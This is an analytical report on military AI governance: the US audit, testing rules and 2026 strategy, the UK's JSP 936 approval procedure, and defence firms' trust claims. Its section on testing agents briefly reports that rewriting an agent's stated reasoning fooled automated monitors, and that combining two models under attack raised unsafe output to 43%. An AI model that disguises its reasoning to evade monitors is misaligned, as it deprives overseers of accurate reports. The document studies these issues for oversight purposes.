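GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps; three agencies that deal with intelligence, maps and weapons of mass destruction; and the commands for special operations and cyber warfare. One official from each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing and aids to tactical decisions. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, EconoTimes reported.

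Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four had not. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or had started to.

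The six officials who had identified risks may have been doing their jobs, since any system complex enough to be worth auditing carries some risk in operations. The four who had found none could be the greater worry, for the same reason that Dstl wants assurance cases to include contrary evidence. Answering "don't know" about monitoring doesn't mean there was none, and Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. But monitoring is much easier to design in than to add later, and an official who doesn't know about it has probably not designed it in.

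GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are. Even if it had drawn the ten at random, finding four that were not aligned with the tenets would be compatible with a true share between about 12% and 74%, at 95% confidence. That would be about 46 to 279 of the 378 AI projects that CDAO officials counted in February 2026. But the sample was not random, as each organisation contributed one project however many it was running. The officials were also reporting on their own work.

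The survey is small, but four projects whose own officials say they don't follow the tenets would be enough to disprove a claim that every Pentagon AI project does. The survey also shows that a project could proceed in 2025 without writing the tenets into its requirements. It can't show the effects of the January 2026 strategy, because the officials answered months earlier.

The audit's findings about the department's central offices do not depend on the sample, and they are more damaging. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for Responsible AI at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The working council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit.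 Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organisations told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out how others had done it.

Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps could not get the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and that the Air Force had too little information about the data and algorithms inside companies' proprietary models. Filling every vacant post would not solve the Air Force's problem, because an assurance case needs evidence that the supplier may decline to hand over.

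GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October 2026.

### Which testing rules bind

Testing has firmer rules. Contractors and government staff carry out developmental testing while the design can still change. Government testers then carry out operational testing under realistic conditions before full production or deployment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes policy, which is mandatory, from guidance, which is generally optional.

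The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the policy for operational testing of all systems, and the manual the department issued the same day applies it to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Guidebooks cover developmental testing of AI. One, from February 2025, is for systems that use AI, and another, which the Department of Defense (2025) added that September, is for autonomous systems. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it.

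| Rule | Form | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) and tenets (2021) | Memos | The department expects people to follow them, but a project can proceed without doing so |
| Testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons (2023) | Directive | Binds the department, which can rewrite it |
| Operational testing, including of AI (2024) | Instruction and manual | Bind the department, which can rewrite them |
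| Developmental testing of AI and autonomous systems (2025) | Guidebooks | Generally optional |
| Approval of operational test plans for major programmes | Statute | Only Congress can change it |

These differences affect how a target recogniser is tested. The advice to search deliberately for its worst failures comes from a guidebook, so a manager short of time may decline to follow it. The provision for test images the developers have never seen comes from the manual and is harder to avoid. Neither is required by statute. The statute in the table requires the director of operational test and evaluation to approve test plans for major programmes, but a programme counts as "major" mostly because of its cost. A cheap munition may not qualify, however much autonomy it has.

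### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026, one of three coordinated memos that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. The list also includes contracting, hiring, data sharing and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network.

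To remove these blockers, the strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. Hegseth called it a "SWAT team" in a speech, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The CDAO, which previously reported to the deputy secretary, has reported to the same under secretary since August 2025. The staff who promote Responsible AI therefore work for the official whose board can waive any Responsible AI requirements not set by statute.

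Every row of the table except the last is non-statutory. Read plainly, the strategy would let the board waive even the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09, which still apply when the deputy secretary waives the senior review. The Pentagon might argue that a general waiver power does not override a directive with its own waiver procedure. The strategy neither mentions the directive nor exempts it. The president's June 2026 memorandum, which outranks the strategy, calls for rigorous testing but does not specify how much. No public record shows the board waiving a test for a weapon, but the strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions.

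Congress can put requirements out of the board's reach by making them law. Both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence act included AI governance frameworks and teams to oversee and assess models, according to National Defense University's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. How much such provisions constrain the department depends on their wording, and a law that only requires a framework leaves the department free to decide what goes in it.

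The strategy also directs the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release. This applies more to commercial models, such as those behind chatbots and planning agents, than to a recogniser trained by a munition's manufacturer. Testing can still take place within the 30 days. If testers ran twenty realistic, independent trials a day and saw no failures, the 600 trials would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5%. That is plenty for a model that drafts letters but may not be enough for one that proposes targets, and the count starts again with the next model. Automated tests run much faster, and early access from suppliers would help, but the deadline still favours evidence that testers can gather quickly.

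The strategy also redefines Responsible AI. The department must use models free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, a requirement that has led to a dispute over contracts. The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy into line. The strategy does not repeal the principles or the tenets, but its definition of Responsible AI does not cover testing, monitoring or the ability to switch a system off. The strategy requires metrics for deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not for errors or unintended harm.

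### Whether delay is the greater risk

The Department of War holds that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It argues that military AI is a race in which commercial models improve so quickly that a force relying on months-old ones falls behind. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the board, said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". The department wants small teams to put systems in operators' hands, gather their reactions within days, and update the software faster than the enemy can adapt.

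This argument has considerable merit. An enemy who changes his camouflage every few weeks can make a thoroughly tested target recogniser useless before it reaches the field, and soldiers can also die while waiting for a working weapon. The Pentagon is slow to deliver new systems. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. Field use also exposes failures that no test range reproduces.

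The strategy does not estimate the two risks it compares, or give evidence that testing causes much of the delay. GAO explains the delay differently, likening testing to the "canary in the coal mine". In its account, programmes begin with unrealistic plans, tests then reveal the faults, and the schedule slips because the faults have to be fixed. If GAO is right, less testing would bring the weapon into service earlier with its faults still in it.

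GAO proposes testing earlier and more often. It compared Pentagon policy with what leading companies do. They involve testers from the start, test in short cycles, collect users' reactions throughout, and use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular product. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases partly matched these practices. The policies for the two routes on which it spends most of its weapons money largely did not, and GAO found no sign of the practices in the plans of the eight programmes it examined. GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

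Digital twins could ease the shortage of trials. Army testers already model their vehicle ranges and can simulate weather that isn't present at the real range on the day of a test. But a simulated tank under a simulated camouflage net is useful only if someone has shown that the recogniser reacts to it as it would to a real one, and the model will not include the next deception an enemy devises.

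Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, warned in WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy risks trading oversight for speed. The legal case against the board is that it shifts the burden of justification. Under the earlier rules, testing was the default, and a manager who wanted to skip a test needed a reason. Once officials class testing as a blocker and the board meets every month to remove blockers, the tester needs a reason to keep it, and oversight becomes an exception that each programme can negotiate. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and layoffs have reduced the staff who buy and oversee systems, so fewer people are able to judge waivers even as the power to grant them grows.

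Some rules may be pointless even if this argument is right, and a board that includes experienced testers might well remove only those. The two sides also tend to have different systems in mind. The case for speed is strong for GenAI.mil, which gives three million staff access to commercial chatbots, because users can see most errors and correct them. It is much weaker for a munition that could attack the wrong vehicle. The strategy applies the same pace and waiver power to both.

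### The operational test office

The director of operational test and evaluation, whose authority rests on statute, is best placed to resist a bad waiver. The director writes policy for operational testing and monitors it across the department, and the board cannot waive the requirement that the director approve test plans for major programmes.

The department can still weaken the office in other ways. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that are redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. A memo in November 2025 called for less oversight of testing and simpler test requirements across weapons buying. GAO had finished its analysis by then and did not assess the memo's effect. The request to cut the office's funding by two-thirds for 2027 would also weaken it.

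An office with fewer people has to read each plan less closely or take longer over it, and taking longer would make the office look like an obstacle. It is also likely to concentrate on the programmes the law requires it to cover. The director can choose to oversee smaller programmes too, where most cheap autonomous weapons would be found. The Senate's draft defence bill would give the director more work on these weapons, but this will achieve little without staff to do it.

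### What testers cannot yet measure

More staff would not solve every problem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for testing AI as still emerging. The hardest systems to test are AI agents, which plan their own steps, consult databases, call other programs and remember what they have done. Agent Network will use them, and the testing rules are more important because the senior review probably does not cover Agent Network.

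Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. They concluded that agents weaken all eight. One assumption is that a system stays the same until someone changes it. An agent that tracks shipping for successive watch officers could pass on its own guesses along with sensor observations, without marking which is which, and those guesses would affect what it does next. After a month it may behave differently from the agent that passed the tests, but its software version would be the same, so rules that call for retesting after a software change would not apply.

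The arithmetic of clean trials also depends on the trials being independent. Each step an agent takes becomes the input to the next, so one early mistake can spoil a whole run, and memory can carry the mistake into later runs. Testers would first have to run the same task many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory, to learn how much results vary by chance. Under the 30-day rule, they might have to repeat this for every new model.

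Testers also have no accepted measure of whether an agent is still pursuing the goal it received. If an agent moves an enemy bridge to the top of a target list, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the list looks the same in both cases. Automated judges, AI models that grade an agent's recorded steps, can help, but they can be fooled. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

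Testing agents separately does not show how they will behave together. In another cited experiment, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Military planning systems probably have the same problem, but these figures do not apply to them because the experiment was a deliberate attack on general-purpose models.

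The gap most relevant to autonomy concerns the officer who approves the agent's proposals. If he accepts nearly all of them, the agent is in effect making the decisions. A high approval rate does not show whether he has stopped checking, because the rate also rises when the agent improves. Richard and colleagues suggest recording rejections and the reasons for them, but leave the wider question of how to test supervision to later research.

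Their conclusions come largely from reasoning about how agents work and from public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones. They ran no tests of their own, and classified programmes may have better methods. They also think testers can support narrower claims as the methods mature, such as that an agent stays within one defined role, or that a separate check blocks certain actions until an officer authorises them. A check that stopped an agent from sending a target to a weapon without that authorisation would limit autonomy directly, and testers could verify it more easily than the agent's judgment. The Barrier Removal Board could waive the check unless Congress wrote it into law.

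## The UK's rules on dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence applies one set of rules, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), to AI in weapons, in software that proposes targets and in personnel systems. Part 1, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. It covers programs that recognise objects in surveillance images and tools that suggest courses of action, so, unlike the US directive, it clearly applies to decision-support systems. It exempts search engines, and office assistants such as Microsoft Copilot when their output carries little risk.

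JSP 936 defines dependability as how far a user can rely on a system to work safely, securely and correctly in a given context. The context includes the task, the surroundings and the people involved, so dependability is close to trustworthiness. The ministry sets no scale for measuring it. Confidence in a system must match how heavily people rely on it, and the officials who own a project's risks judge whether the evidence is adequate. Teams have some leeway, because the cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "ideal end state". A team that can't meet a requirement has to assess and manage the extra risk, but JSP 936 names no official who must agree to this.

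The ministry's five ethical principles date from 2022:

- human-centricity: teams assess the good and bad effects on people over the system's whole life
- responsibility: it is clear who answers for the system and how people control it
- understanding: the people who deal with the system understand it well enough for their role
- bias and harm mitigation: those responsible act early against unintended bias and harm
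- reliability: the system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure

The UK's principles resemble the Pentagon's, but JSP 936 attaches compulsory steps to them. Under "reliability", for example, teams must define the operating conditions and set limits on the system's behaviour, which may cover place, time or function. A loitering munition would therefore need some limit on where, when or what it attacks. JSP 936 does not specify how tight that limit must be.

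### One project from first assessment to approval

Suppose the British Army wants a target-recognition aid for an armed drone. A neural network draws boxes around likely armoured vehicles in the drone's video, and an operator decides whether to attack.

The duties begin as soon as someone sees that the project might use AI. The team must take legal advice and carry out an ethical risk assessment. It has to identify everyone the aid could affect, including operators, civilians and the people it helps to attack, and to consider every mode and level of autonomy. It then gives the project an overall risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The rating decides who must approve the project:

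| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, here the Army, which can delegate the decision |

The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". The aid's most serious risk may be that the operator accepts a box around a tractor and kills a farmer. Without safeguards, the team might rate this risk as severe. It might then add training, a second look through a thermal camera, and a rule that confines the aid to open country. Assuming that all of these work, the team might rate the remaining risk as moderate, and the Army itself could approve the aid.

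One of the safeguards in this calculation is an attentive operator, but testers have no good way to measure whether an operator is still checking. An aid that is right 99 times in a row gives the operator a strong reason to stop checking. The team could therefore keep the decision at a lower level by relying on a check that weakens once the aid is in use.

JSP 936 singles out AI "in kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks, but does not make clear whether teams must refer every such project to the ministry's AI policy unit or only those risky enough to need top-level approval. If only high-risk projects must be referred, the unit might never hear of the aid.

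The developers must keep separate data for training, testing and final verification. They must show that the aid works throughout its operating conditions, including at their limits, and that it behaves safely outside them. There is no pass mark, but JSP 936 suggests that a team may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. If operators without the aid mistake 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones, 149 independent encounters with civilian vehicles without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that operators with the aid make this mistake less often.

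This is a sensible benchmark, but it compares error rates rather than total errors. If the aid lets an operator examine ten times as many vehicles, the operator will make ten times as many mistakes at the same error rate.

The recogniser's supplier must show that it has the people, processes and experience to build it. The origin of all training and test data must be documented, and if the supplier used other firms' software, it must explain why this does not undermine confidence in the result. The ministry demands as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops, but JSP 936 only recommends that contracts cover access to data and algorithms. A team whose contract omits such access may find, as the US Air Force did, that it knows too little about a company's proprietary model.

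The ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook in 2026 that gives suppliers templates for this evidence. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* explains that a "model card" records a model's purpose, performance and limitations, while a "system card" covers the risks of the whole system and its environment. For the aid, a model card could record how often the recogniser confuses tractors with tanks. The system card would also have to cover the camera, the drone and the operator.

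Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to review the legality of new weapons. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, warn that decision-support software may not count as a weapon and so may escape this review. They also criticise JSP 936 for giving almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law, though the law binds the ministry regardless. More seriously, they point out that companies increasingly develop military AI with private money and offer it to the ministry nearly finished. If lawyers find a problem at that stage, the ministry has to pay for a redesign, restrict the system's use, abandon it, or risk breaking the law.

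Once the Army puts the recogniser into service, someone must monitor its performance and operating conditions. A material change to the project requires a new ethical assessment. If the Army later wanted the recogniser to start attacks itself, the team could no longer count the operator's check as a safeguard. The risk rating would probably rise, which would move the decision to a more senior official. JSP 936 therefore makes greater autonomy harder to approve, but only if the team rates the risk honestly.

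### Whether any rating forbids a use

No rating forbids a use. Even a critical rating sends the project to the second permanent secretary or a minister, who may approve it. In the cover note, the ministry says that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, so a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems is impossible. It accepts that some concept might be inherently impossible to use ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that careful design could make any given concept acceptable.

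One argument for this approach is that a ban on munitions that choose their own targets would cover a short search of an empty desert as well as a long search of a town. But a better design does not answer people who object to a machine choosing whom to kill, because they object to what the system does.

JSP 936 contains two prohibitions that don't depend on the rating. Teams must halt development or use when the ethical risks are unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is occurring, until they can manage those risks. They also must not adopt AI where the difficulty of assuring it presents "too much risk". JSP 936 attributes this difficulty partly to imprecise requirements and unpredictable behaviour, which are typical of learned components. It gives no threshold for "too much risk", so an official could reject almost any neural network that starts attacks by itself, or accept them all,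 depending on how strictly they apply the rule.

### Human involvement in weapons

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022) promises an approach that will "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI. The ministry's policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry also says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the wording on human involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

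UK policy rules out weapons with no human involvement at all, and JSP 936 requires teams to state, for every agreed use, where humans are involved and who is responsible. If the use changes, teams must re-examine both. But the policy does not settle whether a person must choose each target, or how long a weapon may search without supervision.

The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while JSP 936 requires human involvement that achieves "meaningful human control" over a system's operation and effects. Control sounds more demanding than judgment, because a commander can use good judgment before launching a munition and then have no influence over what it hits, which would not normally be called control over its effects. However, JSP 936 allows the involvement to come at any point in the system's life, including when people design it and set its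 limits. The ministry could therefore argue that a commander controls a six-hour search because he chose the district, the hours and the type of target. Neither country's wording requires a person to approve each attack.

British and American procedures differ more than their wording. In the United States, whether a weapon needs senior review depends mainly on whether it selects its own targets, not on how safe testers consider it. In Britain, the level of approval depends on the risk rating, so the Army could in principle approve an autonomous weapon itself if it rated the remaining risk as moderate. The British approach works better for target-recognition aids, because the decision to approve a dangerous one can go up to the second permanent secretary even though an operator makes every decision to attack.

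### What the senior officers found

Each of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that all its AI projects have suitable assurance. Its board must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The officers do not test or certify systems. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's summary of the first statements, describes the officers' role as "strategic and facilitative". A statement can therefore show that the Army has a process for assessing its recognition aid, but it does not certify that the aid works.

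By October 2025, seventeen organisations, ranging from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, had appointed an officer. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority said they were not yet using AI. The ministry concluded that implementation was "at a formative stage", but that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity.

All the statements identified a shortage of qualified and experienced staff, which the ministry considers the biggest challenge. The shortage weakens the whole procedure, because JSP 936 sets few numerical requirements and relies on people who can tell good evidence from bad. Organisations also reported that suppliers varied in capability and that they urgently needed more consistent contract terms. Work to turn the policy into practical guidance for particular uses was still under way, and the ministry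 acknowledged that officials working on sensitive projects needed timely expert advice.

The findings are frank in places, but they come from the organisations' accounts of themselves. The ministry does not report how many projects received each risk rating, or whether anyone refused or halted one, so the public can't tell whether the procedure has ever kept a weapon out of service. The same is true of the American senior review.

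### Who could check the evidence

JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, an independent ethics check for large or ethically risky projects. Outside firms that could provide independent assurance are in short supply. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), a study by the Alan Turing Institute with Imperial College London, found that various factors limit both the supply of such services and the demand for them.

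The ministry's rules probably account for part of this. Project managers have little reason to pay for an optional check. A firm offering one would need specialists whom the ministry itself struggles to find, and would often need access to classified data and another company's model.

Government bodies may fill some of the gap. Sari and Evans report that in November 2025 the Defence AI Centre announced an online "AI Model Arena", where suppliers can test their models on defence tasks. In June 2026 the ministry said it would work with the AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, to explore ways of rapidly assessing "any model, from any supplier for any task". This would give project teams a second opinion from outside the project, but still from within government. The aim is very ambitious, and a quick test of the recogniser would not show whether operators check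 its boxes.

Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the general public, according to the *Supporting Resources* for a set of AI ethics training cards made with Dstl. Developers can ask for access through their contacts in the ministry or Dstl. The public can read that a severe risk goes to the second permanent secretary, but not how a team decides whether a risk is severe or moderate, which is the most important decision in the procedure.

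Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy could exploit knowledge of where a recogniser fails. The general criteria for rating risks seem to need less protection. One of the more detailed public statements about AI under JSP 936 comes from the SSRO (2026), which regulates defence contracts awarded without competition. It explains how staff review drafts written by Microsoft Copilot. No comparable statement about a British weapon appears to be public.

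The ministry takes advice from an ethics panel that includes academics and members of civil society, some of them critics. The panel had met ten times by October 2025. It comments on policy and case studies but cannot approve or reject projects. There is also little evidence from actual use. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, even officials with full access would find it hard to tell whether a weapon's error rate in war matched the one in its assurance case.

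### What changed in 2026

The ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No revised Part 1 appears to be public. The Ministry of Defence's main policy statement of the year was a letter to staff in June, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). In it, Defence Secretary John Healey and four senior colleagues announced a taskforce to field AI quickly, including in swarms of uncrewed systems. They also promised a new strategic approach and said they would develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI, but they did not mention JSP 936 or say how the framework would change.

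Healey resigned that summer. Wes Streeting soon replaced his successor, Dan Jarvis, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). The new government has moved just as quickly. In August Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data (Cole and Wilkinson, *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, 2026). This data could improve the recognition aid considerably because it shows real vehicles under real camouflage, but it would be weaker evidence that the aid works in the Arctic or the Middle East.

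Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and more transparency. JSP 936 already requires testing on paper, so a more useful reform might be for someone outside the project to confirm that the tests were adequate. There may be little time for this check. Since April 2026 the ministry has bought AI through a three-month fast lane, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. The three months cover buying and not necessarily testing, but they leave little time to negotiate access to a supplier's data.

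The ministry is also building the Digital Targeting Web, a network that connects sensors and commanders to weapons. In its brief to industry, *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Defence tells companies to "assume automation; prove trust". It also wants humans to remain "in the loop" when AI supports targeting decisions, but describes their role as "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". This may be a drafting slip, and the words may have been meant for the AI, since the accompanying example has human operators validate the AI's outputs. As written, though, the brief does not reserve the decision for a person.

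The project's team has adopted the principle that assurance, law, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". According to the UK Defence Journal, researchers at RUSI, a London defence think tank, replied that safeguards inherently slow a process down. That is true of checks made during an attack, such as a lawyer's review of a target, but assurance completed beforehand can save time. If tests show that the recogniser is very reliable over open country, the Army may let operators there approve its boxes at a glance. The attack is then faster because a person checks less, so the recogniser has in practice gained autonomy without any change to its software.

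## How defence companies and European bodies define trustworthy AI

The Ministry of Defence tells companies to "prove trust" but largely lets them decide what they have to prove. Several companies that sell AI for weapons have published statements on the subject, including Thales of France, Helsing of Germany, and Anduril and Shield AI of the United States. Thales and Helsing promise that people will keep some control over their systems, but neither promise clearly excludes a munition that chooses its own targets. Anduril and Shield AI leave it to the government to set the limits.

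### What the companies promise

Thales' *Trustworthy AI* (2026) gives the most precise definition, with four "pillars": validity, security, transparency and responsibility. A valid system does everything it is supposed to do and nothing else, and "objective evidence" confirms that it meets the requirements for a specific use. Thales therefore asks for both a trustworthy system and assurance that it is one. This demanding standard requires a complete description of what the system is supposed to do, which nobody can write for a program that recognises tanks. Thales wrote the guide for digital services, not weapons, and took its definition of AI from the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to purely military systems.

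Thales' *AI for Critical Systems* (2025) covers defence and lists reliability among the challenges. The company's first slogan, "TrUE AI", did not mention reliability. At the 2019 Paris Air Show, the slogan stood for transparent, understandable and ethical AI, according to Breaking Defense. Thales' web article *Trustworthy AI* adds "reliable" to the acronym. This is an improvement, because a target recogniser could be transparent and understandable and still make too many mistakes.

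The other companies define trustworthy AI in less detail and make more arguments about it. Helsing's *Dedication To Mission* calls for technology that is "understandable, transparent and auditable". Shield AI's general counsel, a former Marine attack helicopter pilot, wants people to be able to "rely on, understand, and control" autonomous weapons (Carlson, 2023, *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War*). Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, judges weapons mainly by their results. According to TechRadar, he told an interviewer that there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology" if better technology would kill fewer bystanders.

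| Company | Properties promised | Evidence offered | Who checks | Limits named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | Validity, security, transparency, responsibility | "Objective evidence" for each intended use | Its own governance and audits, under standards and law | People can take control, in uses agreed with the customer |
| Helsing | Understandable, transparent, auditable technology | Technology open to audit | An internal ethics process and customer governments | Democratic customers; a human "in or on the loop" |
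| Shield AI | Weapons people can rely on, understand and control | Demonstrations, some with the US Navy | The Pentagon, under its testing rules | Pentagon policy and the law of war |
| Anduril | Accuracy and fast improvement | Flight hours, exercises, use in Ukraine | The US military, in trials and in the field | Whatever US law and elected leaders forbid |

The evidence is the weakest part of the case for trustworthiness. Shield AI's main product is Hivemind, software that replaces a pilot or operator. After a demonstration with the Navy in February 2026, a company vice president called it "low-risk", according to ASDNews (2026). A demonstration shows that the software can work on the Navy's equipment, but a single trial without failure shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%. Shield AI may well have much better data that it gives only to its customers.

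### How much autonomy the promises allow

In its ten commitments on digital responsibility, Thales says that people must keep "the capacity to assume control" over AI, "based on the use cases established with the customer". An operator with this capacity can take over a munition but need not have chosen its target. Nobody can take over a munition that flies without a radio link, though Thales and its customer could perhaps agree on a use in which nobody needs to. The company's vice president for AI went further in Thales' *Responsible AI in action*, saying that humans "remain in control of AI at all times". Taken literally, this would rule out a munition with no link, which the written commitment might allow.

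Helsing sells the HX-2, a 12-kilogram strike drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres. According to Helsing's *HX-2*, the drone can "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal", and a human operator "stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions". A person in the loop approves an action before it happens, and a person on the loop watches and can stop it, but an operator can do neither without a signal.

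Both statements can be true if the operator makes every critical decision before the signal disappears. The word "re-identify" suggests that the operator picks a target and the drone finds it again later, which would make HX-2 semi-autonomous in American terms. But at its top speed of 220 kilometres an hour, the drone takes at least 27 minutes to fly 100 kilometres, and by then another vehicle may be standing in the target's place. If "search for" means that the drone finds new targets of a general type, the operator decided only to launch it. Helsing's pledge therefore depends on what counts as a critical decision, and the product page does not define the term.

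Carlson wrote in 2023 that Shield AI was concentrating on aircraft that could resist jamming, mostly for reconnaissance, and not on "automating lethality". In 2024 its co-founder Brandon Tseng said that US weapons would never be fully autonomous because "no one wants that", according to Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide*. This was a prediction about American politics and did not commit the company to anything. By June 2026 Shield AI was demonstrating its Hivemind AI on strike and interceptor drones, according to *Shield AI's Hivemind AI Enables Autonomous Strike Drones Used in Conflict Zones* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

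Luckey is more direct in Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*, where he says "I love killer robots" and compares them to pit traps and sea mines, which also attack without a person deciding at that moment. Carlson cites a 1980s American anti-ship missile that could search for Soviet vessels by itself. They are right that autonomy in weapons is old, but the history of mines also supports restricting it. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, largely because the mines can't distinguish soldiers from civilians.

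Carlson argues more convincingly that AI can give an operator more control over a weapon. A laser-guided missile follows its laser spot regardless of what is there. A missile with a recogniser could be programmed to hit a location only if it confirms an enemy vehicle there, and otherwise to abort. Suppose that operators wrongly choose a civilian vehicle in 2% of attacks and that the recogniser fails to catch one in ten of these errors. Only 0.2% of attacks would hit a civilian vehicle by mistake, provided that the operators stay as careful as before.

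This argument works because the recogniser can only cancel attacks. If the recogniser chooses the targets, its mistakes cause attacks that no person intended. Carlson's essay is therefore a much stronger argument for software that vetoes an operator's choice than for software that makes the choice.

### Who should set the limits

The companies have a reasonable case for naming so few limits themselves. Soldiers won't use a weapon they distrust, so a manufacturer has a strong commercial reason to make its weapons reliable. How much to delegate to a reliable weapon is a political question, and elected governments should answer it. According to Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, Luckey argued in March 2026 that a defence company that goes beyond what the law requires in choosing its customers is asking for a "corporatocracy". He was commenting on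 the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to supply its models for fully autonomous weapons. Helsing also wants "sovereign democracies" to control the ethical trade-offs, although it decides for itself which democracies to work with.

Luckey's argument is convincing against a company that tries to overrule a government, for instance by disabling a weapon during a war, but less convincing as a reason to sell everything the law allows. A government that is refused can usually buy elsewhere, and Angelo reports that the Pentagon soon had agreements with OpenAI and xAI. The argument also depends on elected leaders having set limits. Congress has mostly asked for reports, and appointed officials in the United States and Britain decide how much human judgment or involvement is enough. If governments define the limits only as whatever is "appropriate", companies that wait for governments to set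 them have no definite limit to follow.

Soldiers' distrust can be a very effective check on weapons that don't work. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they often lost communications and failed to hit their targets, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. But this distrust protects civilians less well than it protects soldiers, because soldiers can easily tell when a drone keeps missing but may never learn that one has hit a farmer's lorry fifty kilometres away.

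### Trust as a condition and trust as acceptance

Thales calls trust a "prerequisite" for large-scale use of AI. This could mean that a system must be good enough before anyone uses it widely, or that people must accept it first. Official texts also use both meanings. In its plan for autonomous systems, NATO treats its AI principles as a baseline "to assure trustworthiness", which is a condition the system must meet. In the same plan, NATO separately aims for "public audiences" to trust its use of autonomy, which concerns acceptance.

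The difference matters because a manufacturer can raise people's confidence in the recogniser without making it more accurate, for example with a smoother interface, a plausible explanation for each decision or a run of easy successes.

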